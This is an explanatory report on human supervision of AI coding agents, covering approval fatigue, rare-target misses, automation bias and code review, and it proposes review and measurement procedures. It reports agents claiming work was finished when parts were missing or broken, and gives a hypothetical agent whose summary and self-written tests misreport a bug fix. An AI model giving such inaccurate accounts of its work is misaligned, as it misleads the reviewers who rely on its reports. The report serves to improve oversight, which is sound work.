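This experiment resembles Amelia's afternoon more closely than the clock test does, but it differs in two ways. Her other tasks are also agents, and each one asks her questions, so she returns to every window from time to time. The participants also had no stake in the simulated aircraft, whereas Amelia will have to explain the missing data to her colleagues.

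### Looking for something rare

Wolfe and colleagues (2005) showed that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Participants searched cluttered images somewhat like those a baggage screener sees. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) describes the leading explanation, which is that when targets are rare, people give up each search sooner and want stronger evidence before reporting a target. Amelia would be giving up early if she scrolled through a log for a few seconds and moved on. If she saw the reset command but assumed the agent had a reason for it, she would be requiring stronger evidence before calling it a problem.

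Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, offered a more encouraging explanation. They suspected that people often see a rare target but have already pressed the "absent" key out of habit. They had 20 people look for tools among everyday objects and let half of them correct their previous answer. People who couldn't make corrections missed 10% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 31% when only 2% did. For those who could, misses rose only from 4% to 10%, an increase that could be chance in so small a group.

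The participants took less than three seconds per display on average, so slips of the finger were likely. Radiologists take far longer over an X-ray, and the evidence about them conflicts. Fleck and Mitroff cite a large study that found no significant effect of rarity, but a later experiment by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found one. According to HealthManagement's *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, specialists in that experiment missed 30% of cancers in the clinic but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common.

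Agents' errors are common overall. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken. But particular kinds of error can be extremely rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 forbidden items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A supervisor may therefore become very good at catching unfinished work and still miss a rare command that deletes shared data.

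### What applies to supervisors of agents

The findings on complacency and rare targets probably apply best to supervising coding agents, because a supervisor has other things to do, usually sees agents succeed, and looks for rare dangerous actions among many harmless ones. The sizes of the effects do not carry over, because the laboratory targets are not much like a reset command that would be fine in one project and disastrous in another. Recognising that danger depends on knowing the project, which the experiments leave out.

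The classic vigilance decrement applies less directly. *Examining the Role of Task Requirements* describes the usual test as 40 minutes or more of repetitive watching, and few supervisors watch a log for that long. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user, and only about one stretch in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. Even when people watch for long periods, the decrement isn't inevitable. Kunar and colleagues cite research suggesting that it may not occur when professionals read real mammograms, perhaps because finding a cancer matters so much to them.

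Approving permission requests is closer to the laboratory task. Each request looks much like the last, nearly all are harmless, and the usual answer takes one keystroke.

### Lighter work that is harder to supervise

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September and published the results in November 2026. Although 58% found it very or extremely demanding to track changes across files, sessions or agents, 83% said that agents had reduced their workload.

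Both answers can be true, because one is about the total amount of work and the other is about how hard one activity is. Suppose Amelia used to spend six hours a day on moderately difficult programming. With agents she works four hours, and she spends one of those hours keeping track of three sessions, which is harder than anything she did in the old six. She would truthfully report that her workload is lighter and that supervising agents is very demanding.

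Most respondents (72%) also said that agents reduced the mental effort their tasks required. Wu and colleagues cite an old observation by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge that automation can leave people with the hardest part of a job, monitoring a system they no longer operate.

Both figures reflect opinions, and people may be wrong about their workload just as they are about their speed. The 58% is also not specific to parallel agents, since a developer using a single agent could find it hard to follow changes across many files.

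Whether a supervisor notices a problem depends more on how demanding the busiest ten minutes are than on the total workload. If the retry agent resets the database while Amelia is working through a complicated change in another window, having had an easy morning will not help her notice.

### How often people approve and interrupt

Claude Code originally asked before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests and warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks altogether.

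An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that people are careless, because if 98% of requests are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of them. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes before starting work, which suggests that they think harder about plans. But plans also contain more to disagree with, and a user can reject a safe one because another approach would be better.

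A better test is to show people a request they should refuse. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for what the testers believed was an ordinary coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous could actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in the session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

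The testers worked on unfamiliar code in an environment set up for the study, where a deleted file would not have mattered to them. Developers probably take more care with their own projects, so their rate may be higher than 13.6%. The decline within sessions is harder to dismiss, though it may partly reflect differences between people, since testers who click through requests quickly also get through more of them. Anthropic used the results to justify changing its product's default, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

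Wu and colleagues asked developers about seven types of agent action, such as reading secrets, running destructive commands and connecting to outside services. Of the respondents, 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The share was only slightly lower among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code (61%) than among the rest (67%). Some of these approvals are reasonable, because many actions are routine. But 21% of respondents said they often let agents read secrets or other sensitive files without close review.

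Developers who knew about the risks tended to review less carefully. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users may hear about more incidents and also approve more without close review, but the difference remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

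### Have experienced users learned when to step in?

In February 2026, Anthropic offered a more favourable interpretation of high approval rates. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. A turn is the work between the user's message and the agent's stop. Anthropic concluded that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch the work, stepping in when it needs redirecting.

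This is plausible. Users have to watch an agent at least some of the time to interrupt it, and 57% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they watched agents' output and intervened when needed. Experienced users have also seen many harmless commands, so they have good reason to stop reading each one.

However, experienced users could interrupt more often per turn without paying closer attention per minute of work. Beginners who approve each step can stop the agent by refusing a request, as Anthropic acknowledges, so they have less need to interrupt. An agent on automatic approval may also do more in each turn, which gives the user more occasions to interrupt.

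The figures also come from a changing group of people. Those who reach 750 sessions have kept using the product, and they may have been more trusting or more skilled from the start. Some may have changed a default setting only because it annoyed them.

The main difficulty is that interruptions reflect only the problems people noticed. If experienced users interrupted nine harmful actions, the published rate would be the same whether they missed one other or ninety, but they would be supervising well only in the first case.

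People's reasons for interrupting agents suggest which problems they have learned to notice. In Anthropic's data, people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers intervened because an agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky command. Misunderstandings are common and unfold over minutes, so supervisors get much more practice at catching them than at catching destructive commands.

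Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave their agents more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often and were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. So experienced users have probably learned when to redirect an agent, but there is little evidence that they have learned to catch the rare action that does lasting damage.

### Alerts, checkpoints and length of watch

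For actions that do their damage in a second, the best choice is to block them automatically or make them reversible. Amelia could give agents a separate database and no password for the shared one. In the test with 1,053 people, Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, and this rate did not fall as sessions went on. Because the check still let 11% through, limiting what an agent can reach is safer than relying on any check.

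The remaining approval requests should be few and should show what the action will change. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected line-by-line changes also approved several kinds of sensitive action less casually. They may be more careful people in general, but a request that shows which database a command will affect and how many records the command will erase at least gives Amelia something to check. A short delay before such a command runs, with a cancel button, might let people stop some commands they approved too hastily. Fleck and Mitroff's experiment gives this idea some support, though nobody seems to have tested it with agents.

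Alerts are most useful when an agent has stopped to ask a question, hit an error or made no progress for several minutes, because software can easily detect these situations and supervisors often miss them. But an alert doesn't guarantee attention. Long and colleagues cite a study in which 56% of developers accepted malicious code from an agent despite an explicit warning. Too many alerts would also bring back the problem with permission requests.

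Checkpoints are well suited to catching misunderstandings. The first should come before the agent starts, when Amelia can read its plan and easily correct any mistakes in it. Later ones should come before the agent goes beyond the plan or touches production code. Of the developers surveyed, 65% wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted them to check in when instructions were ambiguous.

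Between checkpoints, Amelia can look at each agent at regular intervals. The table assumes three agents, one minute per look, and an agent that goes off course at a random moment.

| Interval between looks | Looking time per hour | Average delay if every look catches the error | Average delay if half of them do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 36 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 18 minutes | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
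| 20 minutes | 9 minutes | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |

Looking every five minutes would take up more than half the supervisor's time. If she looks every ten minutes, a careful look that always catches the error saves ten minutes of misdirected work on average, compared with a glance that catches it half the time. Before each look, she should decide what to check, such as which files the agent has changed and whether it is still doing the task she set.

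Telling people to be more careful has mixed effects. Kunar and colleagues had 60 people search for cancers in 500 mammograms, 4% of which contained one. Some participants were falsely told that they were missing about 40% of the cancers. They then missed fewer but raised more false alarms, and were no better at telling mammograms with cancer from those without. A stern warning might likewise make Amelia stop more agents, including some that were doing fine.

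Inserting known targets looks more promising. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students search for a letter T that appeared in one display in ten. The researchers added 50 displays with feedback. Half of these contained a T for one group, and all of them did for the other. Both groups found more of the real targets with the extra displays than without them. In a later experiment with two different targets, the extra displays mainly improved detection of the target they contained more often. An organisation could occasionally show supervisors a fake dangerous request that cannot run, but it would have to vary the type of danger and keep the fakes realistic.

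No study establishes how long someone can safely supervise agents. Complacency appeared after about 20 minutes in the flight simulation, but that doesn't make the first 20 minutes safe or set a limit for programmers. For permission requests, the number already answered may be a better guide than elapsed time, because Anthropic's testers rarely refused a dangerous command after 50 requests. If Amelia's attention declines from boredom, switching to another session could help, but if it declines from exhaustion, she needs to stop supervising for a while. Researchers haven't settled which explanation is right, so it is safer for her to rest, with the agents paused or limited to reversible work.

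## Judging the quality of finished code

Amelia can read a pull request for as long as she likes, run the code and return to any line, whereas a log scrolls out of sight. The agent also gives her a summary of its work, a list of passing tests and neatly written functions. All three are useful evidence, but automation bias can lead her to accept them instead of checking the code herself.

### How a tidy pull request replaces a check

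Suppose the ticket list shows 20 tickets to a page, and the agent's repair drops the last page whenever the number of tickets is an exact multiple of 20. The agent reports in its summary that the list now shows every ticket. It also wrote the tests, which pass because it overlooked the same case there and tested only with 45 tickets. The code is tidy, which would suggest care if a person had written it, but an agent can write tidy code whether or not it got the task right.

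Amelia feels that she has reviewed the change after spending five minutes reading the summary, seeing the tests pass and skimming the code. But all of this evidence came from the agent, and she has not tried any cases herself.

Wu and colleagues cite interviews in which developers found unfamiliar agent-written code hard to review and sometimes took passing tests as a sign that it was correct. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) argues, without testing the claim, that people are also prone to accept automatically written descriptions of pull requests. A wrong description can then mislead everyone who relies on it. For example, if it links a small visual change to an unrelated problem, the pull request may go to a reviewer who doesn't know the relevant code.

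### The flight-simulation experiments

Psychologists have studied this kind of error in aviation. In the late 1990s, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students fly a simple simulator, an experiment Skitka describes in *Automation*. The students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, and pressed buttons when they passed points on a map or when gauges entered a red zone. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong advice on six others.

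Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Although the instruments contradicted all six of the aid's wrong recommendations, students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of them, and almost a quarter followed all six.

They made these errors even though, on average, they underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who felt more strongly that the aid had relieved them of responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds. So Amelia may know that agents make mistakes and still fail to check for them.

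Students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. Tests and summaries may likewise help a reviewer on most changes but make certain faults harder to catch.

Skitka's group then tried several remedies with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second person made no detectable difference, and neither did telling students that they must verify the advice or displaying the word "Verify" beside it. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced the number of wrong recommendations they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed as many unannounced events as before. These results give reason to doubt that a second approver or a box marked "I have checked this" will improve code review much. But the second student also had arithmetic problems to solve, so a colleague with nothing else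 to do might help more.

People might follow wrong advice from a computer because they don't check the other evidence, or because they check it but trust the computer more. To find out which, Skitka gave 70 students a written scenario in which the computer and the gauges indicated that different engines had failed. The students knew what each source showed and how reliable it was, and they generally followed the more reliable one. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had probably failed to check the other evidence. If the same is true of code review, reviewers who see the relevant evidence will often weigh it sensibly, and the difficulty is getting them to look for it.

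Experienced pilots made similar mistakes. *Aviation Today's Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulation in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. The same pilots said in a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. *Automation Bias*, a related study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that pilots sometimes remembered seeing confirming signs that had not been there. Amelia could likewise remember checking the last page of the list when she had only read that it worked.

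### Experiments with programmers

An early experiment on programming with AI assistants found that people could be more confident in worse code. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) compared 33 people who had an AI assistant with 14 who did not. Most participants were students. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code on four of the five tasks. In a database task, 36% of those with the assistant and 7% of those without it left their code open to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an input field. Yet on every task, the people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the others did.

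This result is now mainly of historical interest. The assistant often produced JavaScript when people asked for C, and the difference in security across all tasks combined fell just short of statistical significance. But people who submitted insecure answers trusted the assistant more than people who used it and submitted secure ones, which still matters for reviewers.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test of how people review an agent's code. In the experiment, 36 people with at least basic Python skills completed six short tasks with one coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the automatic checks, and in two it had a defect that the checks did not catch. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

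Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 attempts. In 34 of the 43 failed attempts, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they missed the defect as when they fixed it.

Few of them had skipped checking altogether. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

| What the participant did | Attempts, out of 71 |
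|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, such as reading the code directly. They most often missed defects because their checks were too general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In one task the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. The supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five attempts, participants produced evidence of the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

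After seeing the results of their first three solutions, participants fixed 51% of the hidden defects, up from 28%. They checked about as often as before, but their checks were better targeted. Programming skill also helped. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects, while beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so a year of using agents doesn't necessarily make a supervisor a good reviewer.

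One correct result may be enough to make people less careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came between the failure and the defect. The second group included only six people, so this evidence is only suggestive.

The overall rate of 39% is not a reliable estimate for professional review, because participants worked on short exercises, some of which felt unimportant to them, and their success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. They also worked with only one agent at a time, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse people do when other agents are waiting. Developers can also let deliberately harmful code through, as most did in the study that Long and colleagues cite.

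Getting a second AI system to review the code does not necessarily solve the problem. In an experiment with 29 professional developers, described in *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), those who started from an AI-written review looked mainly at the places it flagged and overlooked problems elsewhere. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), summarising what is probably the same experiment, reports that reviewers who had the AI review found a greater number of minor problems, but not of serious ones, and saved no time.

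### A company that set out to double its output

These experiments cover short tasks. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, by He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), examines code review at a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months, and the company placed no limit on spending for AI tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

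Developers who adopted AI early had already been more productive than their colleagues, so comparing users with non-users would have exaggerated the effect of the tools. He and colleagues instead compared each developer's output before and after adoption, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Their preferred model has this form:

log y = α + μ + β·A + ε

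Here y is the number of pull requests a developer opened in a month, α is that developer's usual level, and μ is the effect of anything that affected everyone that month. As in the equation for METR's first trial, A is 1 with AI and 0 without, ε is the unexplained variation, and e^β − 1 is the proportional effect of AI. For example, if a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 28 after adopting AI while comparable colleagues go from 20 to 22, the estimated effect of AI is the difference between 28 and 22, or about 27%.

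This comparison is fair only if adopters would have followed the same trend as their colleagues without AI. Their output was flat in the months before adoption, which supports the assumption. But if a developer also started working differently for another reason in the month they adopted AI, that would still distort the result.

Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, the tenth month after the announcement. AI accounted for only part of this rise. After allowing for company-wide changes, He and colleagues estimate that developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and was about 46% above its earlier level at April 2026 levels of use. The later growth is weaker evidence that AI raises output, because productive developers may simply use AI more.

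The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase. These figures do not measure the value of the additional code.

Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number while reviewers rose to only 1.5 times theirs, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a human review that included at least one written comment fell from 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about 50%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

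Percentages don't show how much the total grew, so the table converts them into approximate counts per 100 pull requests the company had in early 2025. This assumes that the earlier percentages apply to those months.

| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50 | 145 |
| None | 11 | 100 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

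People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests, but there were also about 50% more reviewers, so each commented at nearly the same rate as before. This fits He and colleagues' finding that the median reviewer wrote about three commented reviews a month throughout. Reviewers don't seem to have given up on commenting, but they could write only so many of these reviews, and most of the additional code was approved without comment or received no human review.

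A comment is only a rough sign that someone reviewed the code carefully, though. It may only point out a spelling mistake, and a reviewer can read every line closely and have nothing to say. The figures also don't show how many agents each developer ran at once, but they do show that a company can meet its output target while people check a shrinking share of the code.

### Did the code get worse?

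The share of pull requests that were reverts, meaning changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly, though one would expect it to rise if reviewers were letting many more faults through. He and colleagues also found that within a week of merging a change labelled as AI-authored, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging another change. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so most of the difference in bug fixes is probably because developers were busier. The remaining difference could easily be due to chance, both at one week and at two weeks.

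This is fairly good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weaker evidence that quality stayed the same. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew to an estimated 2.6 times their earlier number, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests overall, and the records don't show whether the fixes were for old faults or new ones. A revert also requires someone to notice a fault, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo that change. A developer with an agent may find it easier to add a fix instead.

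In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment to test whether AI-assisted code is harder for the next developer to work with. They first had 76 developers add a feature to a small Java web application, about half of them with AI. They then randomly assigned each of 75 other developers one of the resulting programs to extend without AI. Nearly all the participants were professionals. The second group took about as long and produced code of similar quality whether or not the first developer had used AI.

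The experiment could reliably detect only a large difference, about two-thirds of a standard deviation or more. If the true effect was small, it had roughly a one-in-six chance of detecting it. The study also took place in late 2024, mostly with assistants that suggested code or answered questions, and each program passed to a new developer only once. The study offers some reassurance about a single AI-assisted feature, but much less about a codebase that agents have been adding to for two years.

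By contrast, Borg and colleagues describe a study of 806 GitHub projects in which adopting the code editor Cursor was followed by many more commits and added lines, but also substantially more complexity and more warnings from static analysis tools, which examine code without running it. The researchers concluded that the early gains in speed tended to give way to a maintenance burden.

Both results can be right. A developer may have no trouble extending one small AI-assisted feature, while hundreds of such additions gradually make a project harder to understand. Also, added complexity may slow later developers, but the Cursor study, as Borg and colleagues describe it, did not time them at work. The Cursor study is still the more relevant of the two to a supervisor who will keep adding agent-written code to the same project, though it wasn't a randomized experiment.

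Developers may not notice how much code they rework. Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with AI*, analysed two years of activity logs from 800 developers, half of whom used AI. The AI users wrote considerably more code and also deleted considerably more. In a separate survey of 62 developers, most thought they had become more productive but saw little change in how they edited code or in its quality. Deleting code can be useful cleanup, so the logs don't show that the code was bad. But together with the survey, they suggest that asking developers is a poor way to find out how much of their code lasts.

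Code that passes every test can still be unfit to merge because it duplicates an existing function or ignores the project's conventions. Research cited by He and colleagues found that agents' pull requests merged faster than people's but were accepted less often. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests labelled as AI-authored were about as likely to be merged as others. Neither comparison shows how often maintainers would reject agent code that passes the tests, because acceptance rates also include changes that fail them. A busy maintainer may also accept a poor change or turn down a sound one that nobody needs.

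Each of these measures covers a different period and leaves out different faults.

| Measure | Period it covers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Passing tests | The moment the tests run | Requirements that nobody tested |
| Acceptance of a pull request | Up to the merge | Faults the reviewer overlooked |
| Reverts | Until someone notices and undoes the change | Faults that someone repairs in a new change |
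| Follow-up fixes by the same author | One or two weeks | Later faults and repairs by colleagues |
| Time another developer needs to extend the code | One further task | Small effects and problems that accumulate |
| Complexity and warnings | The months after adoption | Simple code that does the wrong thing |

A fault in Amelia's retry program that appears only when a supplier's server fails three months from now would escape nearly all of them. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for studies that follow AI-written changes after they are merged and record later defects and maintenance work.

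### A review procedure

No study has tested the following procedure as a whole, but each part addresses a weakness that the experiments found. The main idea is that Amelia should decide what could be wrong with the code before she reads the agent's account of what works.

She should send some pull requests back without reading the code:

- The required checks fail.
- The change combines unrelated tasks, or alters files that have nothing to do with the task.
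- It deletes or weakens existing tests without giving a reason.
- It is too long for her to read attentively in the time she has.
- Nobody needs the result any more.

A supervisor can see most of this from the list of changed files. Asking an agent to split a change takes her a minute or two, but if she approves 900 lines she has only skimmed, a colleague may need days to fix them. If the change is no longer useful, she should close the pull request instead of having the agent improve it.

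For the rest, she should read the original task and write down two or three specific ways the change could fail. The ticket list, for example, might fail when the tickets exactly fill the last page, when there are no tickets, or when a ticket arrives while someone is turning pages. Then she should read the tests to see which of these cases they cover. She should read the code next, starting with the parts where a mistake would do the most harm, such as those that delete data, handle payments or control access. She should read the agent's summary last and confirm each statement in it.

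Next she should run at least one example for each risk on her list, writing down the correct result first. With 40 tickets and 20 to a page, she expects two full pages, so a missing second page is hard to overlook. Without a written expectation, she could see one page of 20 tickets and move on, much as some participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment overlooked evidence they had produced themselves.

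She should also run the agent's new tests on the old code. A test of a bug fix should fail there because the bug is still present, so a test that passes does not check the fix.

An AI reviewer is most useful after the supervisor has finished her own review, because its comments then can't influence where she looks first. She should investigate the problems it reports, but code it doesn't comment on may still have defects.

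A change to the payment system needs the full procedure, but a glance is enough for a wording correction that anyone can undo in a minute. He and colleagues recommend that organisations decide in advance which pull requests can skip human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer check. Deciding in advance matters because almost any change can seem minor at the end of a busy afternoon.

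When Amelia approves a change, she should write down what she tried, for example "40 tickets, two full pages; empty list; did not test new arrivals". This takes a few seconds, and she does not have to rely on her memory. The next reviewer can also see which case nobody has checked yet.

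## Testing and correcting a supervisor's judgement

When Amelia approves a change, she is in effect predicting that it will work. To find out how accurate these predictions and her time estimates are, she has to write them down and check them weeks later.

### Keeping a record of forecasts

Before an agent starts, Amelia writes down how many minutes of her own time the task will take, including review and repairs. When she merges the code, she writes down how likely it is to need a fix within four weeks. She logs her time on a single clock, however many agents are running. After four weeks she looks up any later fixes, adds the time they took, and compares the totals with her forecasts. Invented results for her five tasks might look like this:

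| Task | Forecast | Logged by the merge | Total after four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page repair | 30 minutes | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Export | 40 minutes | 50 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Empty screen | 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Retries | 60 minutes | 75 minutes | 105 minutes |
| Retry tests | 30 minutes | 36 minutes | 36 minutes |
| All five | 180 minutes | 226 minutes | 296 minutes |

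If she had compared the figures on the day of the merge, she would have concluded that the work took 26% longer than forecast. After four weeks the overrun is 64%. If her next few batches have similar overruns, she should multiply her forecasts by about 1.6.

Five tasks are too few to estimate that number reliably, but a consistent bias shows up quickly. If her forecasts were equally likely to be too low or too high, there would be only about a 1% chance that nine or more out of ten would be too low.

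She can check her confidence in the same way. If she was 90% sure that each of 20 changes would need no fix, about two should need one. If she is right 90% of the time, five or more changes would need fixes in only about 4% of such batches, so that result is a good reason to be less sure in future. The record overstates her accuracy if faults take longer than four weeks to appear.

No study seems to have tested whether such a record improves supervisors' estimates. In the closest evidence from coding agents, Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed more hidden defects after seeing how their first three solutions had turned out, though practice may explain some of the gain. METR's staff may have become more cautious in their own estimates because they knew about the errors in its first trial, but not necessarily more accurate.

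Amelia can use the record to correct only her forecasts of how long work takes with agents. To test her belief about how long it would have taken without them, she has to do some of the work by hand.

### What a personal experiment can detect

In the simplest experiment, Amelia lists her tasks and flips a coin for each one to decide whether to use an agent. A standard formula gives the number of tasks she needs in each condition:

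n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / (ln r)²

Here r is the true ratio of task times in the two conditions, and σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the task times, a measure of how much they vary. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if agents made no difference, one experiment in 20 would still appear to show one. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so four experiments in five would detect a true difference of size r.

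A σ of 0.8 is plausible for programming. With that σ and a typical task of one hour, about two-thirds of tasks take between 27 minutes and two and a quarter hours. For a doubling of speed, ln r is 0.69, and the formula gives about 21 tasks per condition.

| True speed uplift | Tasks per condition | Tasks per condition, adjusting for forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 9 | 6 |
| 2x | 21 | 14 |
| 1.5x | 61 | 39 |
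| 1.2x | 300 | 190 |

The last column assumes that Amelia forecasts how long each task would take by hand before the coin flip and adjusts for the forecast, as the researchers did in METR's first trial. Forecasts in that trial correlated at about 0.6 with actual times. If hers correlate as well on the logarithmic scale, they explain 36% of the variation, and she needs 36% fewer tasks. The smallest numbers in the table are slightly too low because the formula is an approximation that is less accurate for small samples.

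At five tasks a day, Amelia could detect a 2x uplift in less than two weeks. Detecting a 1.2x uplift would take 600 tasks, or about six months, and by then she would be using different agents.

If a supervisor stops the test early, even a statistically significant result can mislead her. With 21 tasks per condition, the measured uplift has to be at least 1.6x to reach significance, so if the true uplift is 1.2x, any significant gain she finds will greatly exaggerate it.

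### Randomizing by day instead of by task

This design fails once Amelia runs agents in parallel. Suppose the coin assigns the export to an agent and the retries to her. While the agent works on the export, she writes the retries by hand and stops now and then to answer its questions, which makes her slower than she would be on a day without agents. If she instead waits for the agent to finish, she isn't testing the way she normally works. With half of her tasks reserved for work by hand, she may never have enough left to keep three agents busy.

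She should therefore randomly assign a rule, such as "no agents" or "up to three agents", to each day or half-day and apply it to everything she starts in that period. She then compares the accepted work per hour of her own time under each rule. She can measure the work by adding up the forecasts she made for the finished tasks before she knew which rule would apply. She should take tasks from the list in order so that she doesn't save the ones that suit agents for the days with agents.

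Half-days give her twice as many comparisons, but an agent that starts at 11:50 will still be running in the afternoon. She should not let any agent run past the end of a period, and should count all later review and repair towards the period in which the task began. If most tasks run past lunch, whole days are better. Pairing neighbouring days and tossing the coin to choose which of the two is without agents also helps, because a new model or an easy week then affects both conditions about equally.

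A day contains several tasks, so daily output should vary less than the time for a single task. If the standard deviation of daily output is 0.5 on a log scale, Amelia needs about nine days per condition to detect a doubling of output.

Many supervisors will never go back to working by hand and would rather know whether to run two agents or three. In the earlier queueing example, two agents completed 6.0 rounds an hour and three completed 7.9. To detect that difference, Amelia would need about 52 days with each number, or five months altogether, and the time she spends on review would make the difference smaller. Watching whether unreviewed work is piling up is a more practical way to decide than running an experiment.

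METR has considered randomizing by developer, so that each person uses AI for all their tasks or for none. This would stop participants from keeping particular tasks out of the comparison. But people who refuse to work without AI would be even less likely to join, and the study would need more people to detect the same effect. METR is also considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and fixed tasks that the researchers choose.

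### Measuring what a review misses

None of these experiments measures how many faults Amelia lets through. A colleague can measure this by adding one known fault, called a seeded defect, to each of 20 pull requests and mixing them with ordinary ones. Amelia knows that some pull requests contain seeded defects but not which ones. The ordinary ones are needed because she could catch every seeded defect by rejecting everything. The colleague removes any seeded defects that remain before the code is merged.

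If she catches 12 of the 20, her detection rate is 60%, with a 95% interval from about 39% to 78%. Suppose she also found nine real faults during the same weeks. If she catches real faults at the same rate as seeded ones, there were about 15 real faults and she missed about six. Using the two ends of the interval instead of 60% gives a total between about 12 and 23.

The 20 seeds have to be separate faults. If Amelia reviews five faults four times each, she has only five pieces of evidence. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) compared four versions of an AI code-review process on the same eight cases. An apparent result disappeared once the analysis stopped counting repeated runs on one case as independent. With so few cases, even five wins and no losses for one version would not have been statistically significant.

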